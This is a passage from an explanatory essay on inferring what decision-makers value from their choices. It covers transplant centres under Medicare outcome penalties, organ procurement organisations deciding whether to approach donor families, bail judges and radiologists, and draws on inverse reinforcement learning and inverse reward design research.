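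The last two are incentives, so the repeal may not have brought p down to 0. If the remaining pressures amount to 0.4 of the old penalty, then p fell by only 0.6, so λ is 6/0.6 = 10, and w is 10 − 10 × 1 = 0. The same two weights of 10 and 4 would then imply that all of the caution came from incentives. Comparing rules is therefore much better for showing that an incentive matters than for measuring how much caution would remain without any incentives.

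### How the comparison can fail

The method works only if w stays fixed, but transplantation changes even under constant rules. In Ng's data, the death rate after kidney transplants fell by five percentage points between 2003 and 2012. The number of transplants rose until 2007, stagnated, and rose again in 2010. Ng concludes that simply comparing the years before and after Medicare's 2007 rule can't isolate its effect, because surgeons were also getting better at recognising and treating transplants that were going wrong.

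A change in the supply of organs around the time of a repeal can hide part of the repeal's effect. If more donors become available, patients lose less by waiting, and centres have a reason to refuse more offers. Suppose this lowers the log-odds of every acceptance by 0.6. Acceptance of the kidneys in the example then rises from 27% to 40% instead of 55%, and an analyst who looked only at that class would underestimate the effect of the penalty. An analyst with data on a range of kidneys could still recover the effect, because the extra supply lowers the log-odds equally for safe and risky kidneys, while the penalty changes the weight on risk. This works only if waiting hasn't become especially attractive when the kidney on offer is risky.

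New technology can also make an incentive seem to disappear. Balloon pump use surged after the 2018 heart rules, but Anagnostides and colleagues report that clinicians have since moved to a newer type of pump and that the incentive remains. An analyst who counted only balloon pumps would think clinicians were responding less to the incentive.

Centres may react before a rule takes effect. Medicare published a proposal before its 2007 rule, and the registry's reports cover several past years. On the schedule Ng describes, a transplant in March 2007 counted in the reports from July 2008 to July 2010, well after enforcement began, so a centre that expected the rule had reason to be careful with that transplant. If centres already felt half of the penalty in the "before" period, their weight in that period would have been 7 rather than 4, and a rise to 10 would give a λ of 3, half the true value.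 Ng left 2007 out of the sample, which removes the months when early reactions were most likely.

Values can adapt to incentives too. Suppose that ten years under the penalty have convinced surgeons that risky kidneys are worse than they used to think, and w has risen from 4 to 7. The total weight is then 13. It drops to 7 when the regulator repeals the penalty, so the comparison correctly gives a λ of 6. But 3 of the remaining 7 exist only because of the penalty. If the conviction fades over the following decade, a later comparison would find a drop of 9. The drop of 6 is the penalty's immediate effect, while the drop of 9 also includes its effect on what surgeons think, so an analyst has to decide which to count as incentive. Because Medicare both introduced and repealed its test, an analyst could check whether caution has returned to its old level, but so much else changed in between that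 the answer would be rough.

Finally, surgeons respond to the penalty they fear, which may not be the one in the regulations. Ng writes that surgeons didn't closely follow the p-value in Medicare's three-part test, because they lacked information on how other centres were doing. They watched the ratio of observed to expected deaths instead. A small programme with two deaths when the registry expected one has a ratio of 2, but its excess is far too small for the test to flag. Suppose an analyst compares centres with high ratios, setting p to 1 for those the full test could flag and to 0 for the rest. If surgeons in both groups watch only their ratios, they will be equally cautious, and the analyst will conclude that λ is 0.

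The written penalty was also milder than it looked, because most flagged centres had 210 days to plead mitigating circumstances. Asking surgeons what they monitored, as Ng did, is an easy way to find out which version of the penalty to model.

### Choosing a comparison

Several comparisons are available in transplantation, each with a different source of variation in the penalty.

| Comparison | Source of the variation | What else may differ |
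|---|---|---|
| Before and after a rule | The regulator's decision | Organ supply, technology, staff |
| Centres near and far from a threshold | Each centre's recent results | Quality of care, and what staff learned from recent deaths |
| Before and after a reporting deadline | The calendar | Season, donor supply, staffing |
| Countries with and without the penalty | National regulation | Training, payment, patients, allocation rules |
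| Randomly chosen regions | A lottery | Little, if there are enough regions |

Ng combined the first two, so changes that affect all centres equally, such as better drugs, cancel out of the estimate. But any fear that all centres share also cancels out. Suppose the weight on risk was 4 everywhere before the rule, and rose to 10 at centres near the threshold and to 6 at centres far from it. The method gives (10 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 4, though the rule added 6 at the centres near the threshold.

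Comparing decisions just before and after a reporting deadline makes it easier to believe that w stayed fixed than comparing them across several years, because surgeons' values and skills hardly change between April and May. The reporting windows close in April and October. Heart acceptances do rise in May, though the cause isn't established. An incentive should also produce a rise in November, when the season is different, but Anagnostides and colleagues single out only the spring rise. Even a convincing effect would mostly concern timing. If a centre puts off a risky transplant until after the deadline, we learn that it cares about the deadline, but we can't infer from the delay how many organs it refuses altogether because of the penalty.

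Comparing the United States with other countries could reveal caution that all American centres share, which neither of these designs can detect. The lower French discard rate may not be due to incentives alone, because w is very unlikely to be the same in two countries whose surgeons trained in different hospitals and treat different patients. Comparing safe and risky kidneys within each country would help. If American surgeons are simply stricter, they should refuse more of the safe kidneys as well, whereas a penalty for failures should mainly increase refusals of the risky ones.

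Random assignment deals with most of these problems, and Medicare used it to choose the regions for its current kidney trial. But the trial changes a different incentive by rewarding hospitals for performing more transplants. It will show how surgeons respond to being paid for volume, but we can't directly infer from that how they respond to being punished for deaths.

### When surgeons saw their own results

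The comparisons so far treat any response to a measure as a response to an incentive. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) questions this in a study of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, where the state began publishing report cards on their results.

If surgeons cared only about profit, a report card would matter to them only because it could win or lose them patients. But surgeons may also want to do well for its own sake, and a report card can show them how their record compares with their colleagues' after adjusting for how ill the patients were. They are less likely to know this already than which of their patients died.

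Kolstad used the fact that these two things differ between surgeons. Some stood to gain or lose a good deal of business, which Kolstad estimated from how patients chose between surgeons. Others learned something surprising about their own performance that had little to do with demand. In the notation of this section, there are two incentives with two strengths:

response = λ₁ × (profit at stake) + λ₂ × (news about one's own performance)

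Because the two strengths don't vary together, the data can separate their effects. The intrinsic response, which is the response to news unrelated to demand, was four times as large as the response to profit.

For organ offers, this means that λp may include some of the surgeons' values. A team that turns cautious after a bad report may be afraid of Medicare, or it may be distressed to learn that its patients are dying more often than they should. An analyst who removed the whole response as a distortion would also remove any such distress, which patients presumably want their surgeons to feel. For kidneys, though, Stith and Hirth found no significant reaction to bad published results until Medicare attached a penalty to them. This suggests that fear of the regulator was the main cause, at least for the number of transplants centres performed.

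The factor of four applies to the money that was at stake in Pennsylvania, and it would probably be smaller where a bad report could close a programme. Patients also might not approve of a surgeon's intrinsic motives. A surgeon who hates to rank below colleagues can improve their record by operating better or by avoiding difficult cases. Ng cites a 2003 study by Dranove and colleagues, which found that report cards in New York and Pennsylvania led to patient selection and worse health outcomes. Kolstad's study is good evidence that surgeons are not motivated only by money, but what they do for other reasons can still diverge from the intended values.

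### What several environments can identify

Researchers in reward learning have proved conditions under which observations from several environments are enough to identify a reward. Their theorems assume that the reward stays fixed while the consequences of each action differ between environments. A change in a penalty can be put in this form, although it looks like a change in the reward itself. If we treat closure of the programme as an outcome that the centre dislikes by a fixed amount, λ, then a change of rule alters only p, the chance that one more failed transplant leads to closure. With p = 0.01 and λ = 600, the penalty adds 600 × 0.01 = 6 to the weight on risk, as in the first example.

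Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an experimenter could learn about an agent's values by choosing its environments. They distinguish ambiguity from the arbitrary choice of unit and zero point, which never affects behaviour, from ambiguity that remains because the right experiment hasn't been run. In one of their mazes, an agent always walks to square x, so we can't tell whether it also values square y. The experimenter could move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent then goes to y, it must value y, and the distances indicate how much.

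They prove that an experimenter with complete control needs few environments. The experimenter first finds the best and worst situations through a knockout contest. In each round, the agent chooses between staying in one situation and moving to another, for many pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates. The experimenter then compares every other situation with a gamble between the best and the worst, repeatedly halving the range of possible odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent between a situation and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best, that situation is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 1,000 situations and a precision of 1%, this takes about 27 environments (10 to find the best, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the odds).

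Amin and Singh call such control unrealistic, and it would be unthinkable in transplantation. They also studied an experimenter who can only move walls in a 10-by-10 maze where the most valuable square is worth 10. The best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. When the choice of environments is limited, they recommend picking the one expected to rule out the most remaining rewards. A regulator that wanted to learn what centres value could use the same idea to choose which rule to try in which region.

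The analyst usually cannot choose which environments to compare. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that for softmax decision-makers, two environments are typically enough to identify the reward up to an added constant. The two imaginary centres illustrate why. Both accepted 44% of offers, but their decisions differed once the waiting patient might die before the next offer.

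Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this result into a test that an analyst can run. Because of potential shaping, a single record leaves one free number, v(s), for each situation s. If two records come from the same reward, the rewards inferred from them have to agree:

ln P₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − β₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = ln P₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − β₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

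Here P is the observed probability of an action, p(s′ | s, a) the chance of each next situation, and β the discount factor. Each combination of situation and action gives one equation, so n situations with two actions, accepting and declining, give 2n equations for the 2n unknown values of v. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if 2n − 1 of these equations are independent (that is, the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1). Two rules that work the same way in practice would give many redundant equations, and the reward would not be identifiable up to a constant.

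Rolland and colleagues point out that both records can come from one expert in a changing environment, as long as the reward stays fixed and the expert adapts to each change. The before-and-after comparison is an example of this, and it makes the same assumption about w.

They also prove that if some part of the situation develops independently of what the expert does, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. The arrival of donors comes close to meeting this condition. A surgeon may be happier in weeks when good organs arrive, but the surgeon's decisions can't reveal this because they don't affect which organs arrive.

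The ambiguity is often harmless for the same reason. In one of their tests, an agent crosses a grid while a wind it can't influence pushes it around. They never recovered the true reward, but four experts in different winds were enough to compute the best behaviour in a new wind. In another test, they modelled a firm's investments with 400 situations. The equations had rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. Once they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they could recover it exactly.

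Models of organ offers usually make that kind of assumption, which is encouraging if the list of features is complete. A model with no feature for the penalty could pass the test and still attribute the penalty's effect to donor age.

Nobody knows exactly how situations develop, so the chances have to be estimated, with some error. Rolland and colleagues show that a measure of how far the equations are from being redundant has to exceed this error by a margin. For two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the measure must be at least 1.8 times the error. A small change in a rule may therefore be enough to identify the reward if the chances are known exactly, but not if they are estimated.

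*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that some environments are more informative than others. In its example of two small mazes, a reward learned in one works in both, while a reward learned in the other may fail when the agent moves to the first. Something similar should hold for penalties. A centre that refuses every risky kidney for fear of penalties reveals little about which of them it would prefer, so records from a lenient period are probably more informative.

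*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when players respond to one another, a single fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to recover a player's reward exactly, so it seeks a reward that produces approximately the same strategic responses. Transplantation is such a setting because OPOs may change which centres they call when a regulator changes the rules for centres. Surgeons in the second period may therefore receive different offers than they would have under the first period's rules.

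### Reading a written rule as evidence

All these methods start from the expert's behaviour. The penalty is also an objective that somebody wrote for a purpose. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence about the intended one, and interpreting it in light of the circumstances its author had in mind.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on ground that has only dirt and grass. Later the robot comes to lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives in. Alice would have written the same reward whether or not she minded lava, because there was none where she tested. A robot that takes this into account remains uncertain whether she minds lava and, if it plans cautiously, goes around.

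The formal assumption is that authors tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they are thinking of:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(c × U)

U is the value of the resulting behaviour in that environment under the intended reward, and c is the author's competence. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward. The calculation resembles IRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by having the robot compute what the written reward would make it do in the original environment, then treat that behaviour as expert demonstrations.

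The method would compare two possible intentions behind Medicare's 2007 test. Intention A is that transplant recipients should survive. Intention B is that recipients should survive and that patients should not die waiting because centres refuse usable organs. If the regulators assumed that centres would keep answering offers as they always had, they would have expected the same refusals under any test. The survival test would then be an equally sensible choice under A and B, so an observer who began with even odds between them would still have even odds after reading it.

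The answer changes if the regulators foresaw that centres would refuse more organs. Suppose they were choosing between a survival test and a balanced test that also counted deaths on the waiting list. With c = 1, let the survival test be better by 1 under A and worse by 1 under B. They would choose the survival test 73% of the time under A and 27% under B, so seeing them choose it would raise the probability of A from 50% to 73%.

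The record partly shows what the regulators foresaw. They knew of the liver centre accused of mass refusals, so they knew that centres could do this. But they cited that centre and set a minimum number of transplants, and both facts favour B. Inverse reward design is only as reliable as our knowledge of such circumstances. It also assumes a single author with a coherent aim, which probably doesn't fit a federal regulation well.

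In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the system picks the most informative questions to ask the designer, who answers by choosing between possible rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system to do acceptably under a whole set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, instead of trying to find the single intended reward. For a system that advises on organ offers, the set might include one-year survival, ten-year survival and survival counted from the day a patient joins the list. The designer would still need to know how well each measure correlates with the true aim, and a correlation estimated before centres began to protect their ratings might not hold afterwards.

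## Separating mistaken beliefs from preferences by using outcomes

Comparing rules can remove some of the effect of an incentive from an inferred reward, but it doesn't remove the effect of mistaken beliefs. To find those beliefs, an analyst has to compare decisions with what happened afterwards.

Suppose a centre accepts a kidney whenever it believes the chance of success is above some threshold. The threshold reflects how much the centre dislikes a failure compared with how much it values a success. A centre that declines a kidney with an 80% chance of success may have forecast 60% and required 70%, or forecast 80% and required 90%. The kidneys that a centre only just accepts are the most informative, because the centre believes their chance of success is right at the threshold. The table gives the actual success rates of these kidneys at three made-up centres.

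| Centre | Success it requires | Forecasting error | Younger donors: actual success when barely accepted | Older donors: actual success when barely accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 90% | None | 90% | 90% |
| Pessimistic | 70% | 20 points too low for every kidney | 90% | 90% |
| Pessimistic about older donors | 70% | 20 points too low for older donors | 70% | 90% |

Outcomes can be used to identify the centre that is pessimistic only about older donors. It would have more successes if it replaced the worst few kidneys it accepts from younger donors with some it declines from older donors, so it is making a mistake unless it has another reason to be strict about age. But the demanding centre and the generally pessimistic one make the same decisions and have the same outcomes, because lowering every forecast equally has the same effect as raising the threshold. An analyst needs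 a further assumption to tell them apart.

### Results exist only for the cases somebody pursued

Nobody learns how well a kidney would have worked in a patient who didn't get it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It distorts an analyst's estimates whenever the decision-maker knew something that isn't in the record.

In a hypothetical group of 100 potential donors with identical records, a coordinator at the bedside can see that 50 have an 80% chance of leading to a transplant and the other 50 have a 20% chance. The coordinator pursues 40 of the more promising donors and 10 of the others. Of these 50, 34 lead to a transplant (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10), a rate of 68%. An analyst who sees only the records would expect the same rate among the 50 donors the coordinator did not pursue, and would conclude that the coordinator missed 34 transplants, when the true number is 16 (0.8 ×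 10 + 0.2 × 40).

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that the standard statistical corrections often fail even when the record is complete. They typically give extra weight to pursued cases that resemble the neglected ones, which is impossible if nobody ever pursued a similar case. The paper proposes using experts' consistency to fill some of the gaps. That could work where experts agree because the answer is obvious, but it would be risky for organ offers, since centres may all refuse some class of kidneys for fear of hurting their ratings.

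The usual remedy for hidden knowledge is an instrument, something that shifts the decision without otherwise affecting the outcome. Suppose a rota determines which coordinator is on duty. A more willing colleague, faced with 100 similar donors, pursues all 50 promising ones and 30 of the others, and gets 46 transplants, 12 of them from the 30 extra donors, a rate of 40%. Because the rota is unrelated to the condition of the organs, the analyst learns that the next donors in line were much less promising than the 68% average suggested. Neither coordinator pursued the last 20, so the analyst must still assume how quickly success falls off.

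### The decision to approach a family

*Improving Organ Procurement Operations* (Adam, Agarwal and Ghassemi, 2026) applied these ideas to a decision that comes before any organ offer. When a patient on a ventilator meets agreed clinical criteria, the hospital must refer them to the local OPO. OPO staff assess the patient and decide whether to ask the family about donation.

The study covers everyone referred to four OPOs between 2016 and 2021, except people who survived and those whom staff ruled out at once for reasons such as active cancer.

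| Stage | Potential donors |
|---|---|
| Referred and assessed | 35,856 |
| OPO approached the family | 11,313 |
| OPO obtained consent | 7,018 |
| Surgeons recovered organs | 5,490 |
| At least one organ transplanted | 5,164 |

The biggest drop comes at the step that the OPO alone decides, which is whether to approach the family. The OPO never approached the families of 68% of these patients.

Adam and colleagues model the decision as a bet. Count the value of a successful donor as 1. An approach costs Cₐ whatever the family answers, and if the family consents, preparing the donor and looking for recipients costs a further Cₚ. Let κ be the chance of consent, and p the chance, as the OPO sees it, that a donor with consent will lead to a transplant. The expected gain from an approach is

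κ(p − Cₚ) − Cₐ

which is positive when

p > Cₚ + Cₐ/κ

The right-hand side is the OPO's threshold. It rises when a family is unlikely to consent, because the OPO pays for the conversation and will probably get nothing from it.

The OPO's belief has its own formula:

p = Φ((b₀ + b·x + ρη) / √(1 − ρ²))

Here x lists the recorded facts, such as the patient's age and kidney function, and b is the weights the OPO gives them. The constant b₀ sets the OPO's general level of optimism. The term η is what staff notice that isn't in the data, such as the patient's neurological state, and ρ is how informative they take it to be. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the total into a probability. The true chance of a transplant follows the same formula with its own values of b₀, b and ρ, so a mistaken belief is a gap between the OPO's values and the true ones.

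### A donor registry as the instrument

About a third of the patients had registered as organ donors, usually while getting a driving licence. Registration makes consent much more likely, which lowers the OPO's threshold. But once the analyst has accounted for age and the other recorded facts, registration should be unrelated to how well someone's organs work at death. The extra approaches to registered patients' families can then be used in the same way as the more willing coordinator's extra approaches in the example.

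Adam and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether registration is unrelated to hidden differences in the organs. Registration also barely changes the OPOs' decisions. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 829.5 for registration's effect on consent but only 14.1 for its effect on approaches, where 10 is the customary minimum. The effect on approaches is small because Cₐ is estimated at only 0.002, compared with 0.404 for Cₚ. Halving the chance of consent from 60% to 30% therefore raises the threshold from 40.7% to just 41.1%. Because registration changes decisions so little, the correction for hidden knowledge probably depends heavily on the assumption that the hidden factors follow bell curves.

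The instrument deals with missing outcomes, but it can't by itself distinguish general pessimism from a high threshold. For that, Adam and colleagues lean on two calibration assumptions:

- The OPO is right, on average, about how many donors with consent lead to a transplant (5,164 of 7,018, or 74%).
- The OPO is also right, on average, about the donors it only just decided to pursue.

An OPO can see both rates and has reason to care about them. The analyst can find borderline donors by looking for patients whose families the OPO approached even though the patients' records made an approach very unlikely. Presumably something missing from the records led the OPO to approach them. If 40% of such donors lead to transplants once their families consent, and the OPO knows this, then its threshold for approaching a family must be about a 40% chance of transplant given consent.

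If the OPO wrongly thinks that only 30% of them will succeed, its real threshold is 30%, and the method misclassifies its pessimism as caution. Adam and colleagues therefore warn that their model may make beliefs look more accurate than they are. They also assume that the OPO knows each family's true chance of consenting and that costs and rewards are the same for every donor.

### What the OPOs missed

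If the OPOs had approached every family and every family had agreed, surgeons would have transplanted organs from an estimated 13,103 of the patients. They actually transplanted organs from 5,164, or 39% of that number. Adam and colleagues attribute 72% of the missed donors to family refusals, 16% to conservative preferences and 12% to miscalibrated beliefs.

The OPOs ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77, compared with a best possible score of 0.87 using the same information. But when the true chance of a transplant was above 50%, they underestimated it three times out of four. They could still be right on average about donors with consent, because many of the underestimates were for people they had passed over.

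With accurate beliefs and unchanged costs, the OPOs would have approached 4,705 families that they left alone and skipped 2,323 that they approached. The number of transplanted donors would have risen by 955, or 18%. About half of that gain could have come from better ranking alone, without approaching more families.

The split between beliefs and preferences depends on the order of the calculation. Correcting beliefs adds 955 donors, or 12% of those missed. Approaching everybody after that adds another 1,240, or 16%. But an OPO that approaches everybody doesn't need forecasts, so if the calculation began with that step, it would add all 2,195 donors and correcting beliefs would add none. The label "conservative" also covers any threshold above zero, including one that spares staff from pursuing patients with a 5% chance of success.

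The 72% also needs careful interpretation because it includes families whom nobody asked but who the model predicts would have refused. It represents 5,744 donors, but only 4,295 of the families that the OPOs approached did not consent, so at least 1,449 of the refusals are predictions.

### Asking nearly everyone

Adam and colleagues recommend approaching the family of every patient without an absolute medical bar to donation. They estimate that this would have produced 43% more transplanted donors. The policy is simple to carry out and makes the OPO's forecasting errors irrelevant. Although refusals account for most of the missed donors, modest improvements in consent would have added fewer donors than approaching many more families. Raising the consent rate by five percentage points would have added 5%, and bringing consent among non-White families up to the rate among White families would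 have added 8%.

This would mean 24,543 more approaches and 8,757 more families who consent. Only a quarter of those consents would lead to a transplant, compared with 74% now, so most of the additional families would agree to donation and then learn that the organs were not used. Adam and colleagues also cite news reports of OPOs that continued the donation process with patients who showed signs of regaining consciousness, and they call for enforced safeguards alongside any effort to increase approaches.

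They estimate the savings to Medicare at $608 million, mostly because transplant recipients no longer need dialysis, and the extra cost to OPOs at $378 million. To get the cost figure, they multiply Cₚ by an OPO's typical revenue per donor, about $105,000, which gives roughly $42,000 for each extra consent. This figure is less reliable than it looks because Cₚ is the value that makes the model reproduce the OPOs' decisions, not a cost taken from their accounts.

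### What the cost term contains

Adam and colleagues call Cₐ and Cₚ "as-if" costs, meaning that the OPO behaves as if these were its costs, and say that regulatory incentives can shape them. An OPO receives its standard fee only for organs that surgeons transplant, so doubtful donors are a poor investment, although Medicare's year-end payments partly correct this for kidneys. OPOs had also faced few consequences for recovering too few organs. For these reasons, Adam and colleagues suspect that Cₚ is higher than the real expense.

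The model therefore separates beliefs from preferences, but it does not separate values from incentives. A threshold of 41% could reflect staff time, lost fees, the regulator's indifference, or reluctance to trouble grieving families when success is unlikely. A machine that combined accurate forecasts with this threshold would rank donors better than the OPOs did, but it would still neglect doubtful donors, whatever mixture of reasons led to the OPOs' threshold.

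Even beliefs and preferences are less clearly separated than one might conclude from the percentages. The model assumes that costs and rewards are the same for every donor, so any real difference in them must appear elsewhere, such as in the estimated beliefs. For example, OPOs earn a fee for each organ. If an OPO passed over people who could give only a single kidney because they bring in less money, it would appear pessimistic about those people's chances.

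Something like this may have happened over time at the OPO labelled D. In the model, its optimism rises every year and ends well above its 2016 level, while the true chance of a transplant shows no clear change until 2021. The staff may have become more hopeful. Regulators were also preparing a stricter rule for OPOs during those years, which may have made D more willing to take chances. The model would show that willingness as rising optimism too, because it does not let costs change from year to year.

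The estimates of ρ raise a similar question. The OPOs acted as if their unrecorded impressions were quite informative, with ρ between 0.43 and 0.60, but the true values were only 0.04 or 0.05. If a patient's recorded facts suggest an even chance of a transplant and staff form an impression one standard deviation better than usual, their forecast rises from 50% to 72% with ρ at 0.5, while the true chance, with ρ at 0.04, rises only to 52%.

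η is only the part of the decision that the recorded facts and the threshold don't explain. Taken literally, the result means that staff put great faith in impressions that were nearly worthless. But a coordinator who was busy at another hospital, or a referral that came too late, would also produce decisions unrelated to the record or to the quality of the organs. The model would count a staff shortage as a misjudgement of donors, even though another coordinator might help and better forecasts would not.

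Finally, the outcome used to judge the OPOs depends on transplant centres' decisions, because a donor counts as a success only if a centre accepts an organ. If centres refuse usable kidneys to protect their ratings, the actual chance of a transplant is lower, and an OPO with perfect forecasts would learn not to pursue those donors.

### Bail judges

Economists have worked on the same problem in courts, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The decision is supposed to rest on a forecast, such as whether the defendant will come back to court, and nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which helps the analyst because lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

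In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, then used an algorithm to choose which of them to detain to match stricter judges' detention rates. This requires outcomes only for defendants who were actually released. In one simulation, the algorithm could have cut pretrial misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

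An algorithm that predicts misconduct better than judges do might still be worse at achieving what the judges want, since they might care especially about violent crime or racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues call such aims omitted payoffs. They measured these outcomes too and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This check works well for payoffs that an analyst can name and measure. A judge's fear of a newspaper story about a released defendant, or a surgeon's fear of a bad report, would be harder to check.

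Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows that without further assumptions, no one can prove that a decision-maker has forecast badly. If a judge might care about every characteristic of a defendant for its own sake, some set of preferences will justify any pattern of releases. Any pattern can also be justified if the unseen outcomes could take any value, because the judge might have had excellent private information.

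An analyst can detect mistakes if some characteristics affect only the judge's forecast, not what the judge wants, and if the analyst can put limits on the unobserved outcomes. Random assignment of cases to judges can supply those limits. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 95% of defendants of one race with similar charges and records, and 10% of those released miss court. Even if all those detained would have missed court, the rate for the whole group is at most 14.5% (0.95 × 10% + 5%). A strict judge releases 60% of a similar group, and 8% of those released miss court. They account for 4.8 of the 14.5 points, which leaves at most 9.7 points for the 40% detained. At most about 24% of the detained defendants (9.7 / 40) would therefore have missed court.

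Suppose the strict judge also released some defendants of the same race who had often missed court before, and 40% of them failed to appear. The judge has then released a riskier group while detaining a safer one. If past absences matter to the judge only as a sign of future ones, neither a strong dislike of missed court dates nor private information can justify this.

Using tests of this kind, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. These judges responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and high-risk defendants. The 20% is a minimum share of judges, but Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, which reports that the data covered 758,027 decisions, presents it as how much more accurate an algorithm would be.

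Automating only the decisions where these judges erred would do at least as well as the judges, and in some cases up to 20% better, on a measure that combines missed court dates with the number of people detained. Automating all their decisions could do up to 25% worse, depending on how the two outcomes are weighted. Showing that someone predicts badly in some cases is therefore a poor argument for replacing them in the others.

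Rambachan's first condition, that some fact about the donor matters to a surgeon only because it affects the chance of failure, would be hard to meet for transplant centres. The registry adjusts centres' ratings for some risk factors and not for others, so two kidneys that are equally likely to fail can pose different threats to a rating. A surgeon who treats them differently may still be forecasting accurately.

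The same ambiguity affects studies of discrimination. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants, including those whom judges had detained. They found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates in New York City remained after accounting for differences in risk. They also modelled the causes and found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges use race as a clue to risk. A judge who requires Black defendants to be lower-risk than white defendants before releasing them may be prejudiced or may hold a false stereotype about them, much as a transplant centre that is strict about older donors may dislike the risk or misjudge it.

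### Radiologists who know their limits

In the coordinator example, the more willing colleague pursued everyone the first coordinator would have pursued, and others as well. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, show that this pattern may not hold, using radiologists who were looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they should have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in how much they feared missing a case.

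This is because radiologists also differ in skill. A radiologist who can't reliably tell a sick lung from a healthy one, and who thinks missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, is right to diagnose pneumonia more readily. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimate that differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in diagnosis. A transplant centre that refuses many kidneys might likewise be responding sensibly to the fact that it struggles to judge them. If so, training would help more than changing its incentives.

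According to Adam and colleagues, this model assumes that radiologists know how informative their own impressions are. Taken at face value, the large gap in ρ in the OPO estimates suggests that professionals can be badly wrong about this. A radiologist who overestimated how informative their impressions were would diagnose less readily than they should, and the model would underestimate how much they cared about missed cases.

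Other researchers have made different assumptions about what experts know. In *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016) studied how doctors choose patients for diagnostic imaging. To separate differences in doctors' tendency to test any given patient from differences in how much patients stood to benefit, they assumed that doctors know the constant in the formula for the outcome, which sets its general level. Adam and colleagues couldn't make that assumption, because one of their questions was whether OPOs underestimate how many usable donors there are.

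The table compares what each study has to assume, with an example of someone who would violate the assumption.

| Study | Decision | Assumption | Who would violate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues | Approaching a donor's family | Forecasts are right on average and at the threshold, and every donor is worth the same | An OPO that prefers donors with several usable organs |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Ordering a scan | Doctors know the general level of risk | A doctor who thinks a disease is commoner than it is |
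| Chan, Gentzkow and Yu | Diagnosing pneumonia | Radiologists know their own accuracy | An overconfident radiologist |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Releasing a defendant | Judges share the same aims and the same private information | A judge who is deliberately lenient with the young |
| Rambachan | Releasing a defendant | Some characteristics matter only to the forecast | A judge who feels sorry for people with long records |

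The assumption listed for Kleinberg and colleagues is Rambachan's interpretation of what their comparison requires to show that judges make mistakes. Rambachan's own assumptions are the weakest in the table, so the conclusions are more limited. The test can show that a judge errs and bound how far the judge's beliefs under-react or over-react, but it can't identify one exact set of beliefs and preferences. Adam and colleagues get precise percentages because they assume more.

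### Kidney choices and survival

Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini, whose estimates of the years of life added by kidney allocation appeared earlier, had to analyse choices and survival together because patients receive a given type of kidney only if their surgeons accept it.

Suppose surgeons accept older kidneys mainly for patients who can't safely wait. These patients would live 5 years without a transplant and 8 with one. The surgeons decline the same kidneys for healthier patients, who live 9 years. An analyst who compared the two groups would conclude that an older kidney shortens its recipient's life by a year, when it adds three. Adjusting for recorded health would fix this only if the registry contained everything the surgeons knew.

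Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini take their instruments from the allocation system. Two similar patients may get very different offers because of their places on the list and who happens to die nearby that month. If these chance differences affect how long the patients live only through the transplants they lead to, researchers can use them to estimate what a transplant does for someone whose surgeon would not have accepted the kidney in other circumstances.

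Organ offers have one advantage over bail decisions, which is that when a centre declines a kidney, an analyst can often see how the kidney did in someone else and how long the original patient lived without it. The analyst still can't see how that kidney would have done in the original patient.

A joint analysis of this kind can show that surgeons turn down kidneys that would have lengthened their patients' lives, but not why. They may have underestimated the benefit, or they may have forecast it correctly and cared about something else, including the rating. The timing of failures can help distinguish these explanations, because the rating counts only failures in the first year. An analyst could compare kidneys that add the same number of years on average but differ in their risk of early failure. If a centre avoids the ones that tend to fail early, and does so more when it is close to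 a regulator's threshold, an error about total survival is an unlikely explanation. Some of that avoidance could still be for the patient's sake, since losing a kidney within months means going through major surgery for little benefit.

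## Asking clinicians, patients and the public what they value

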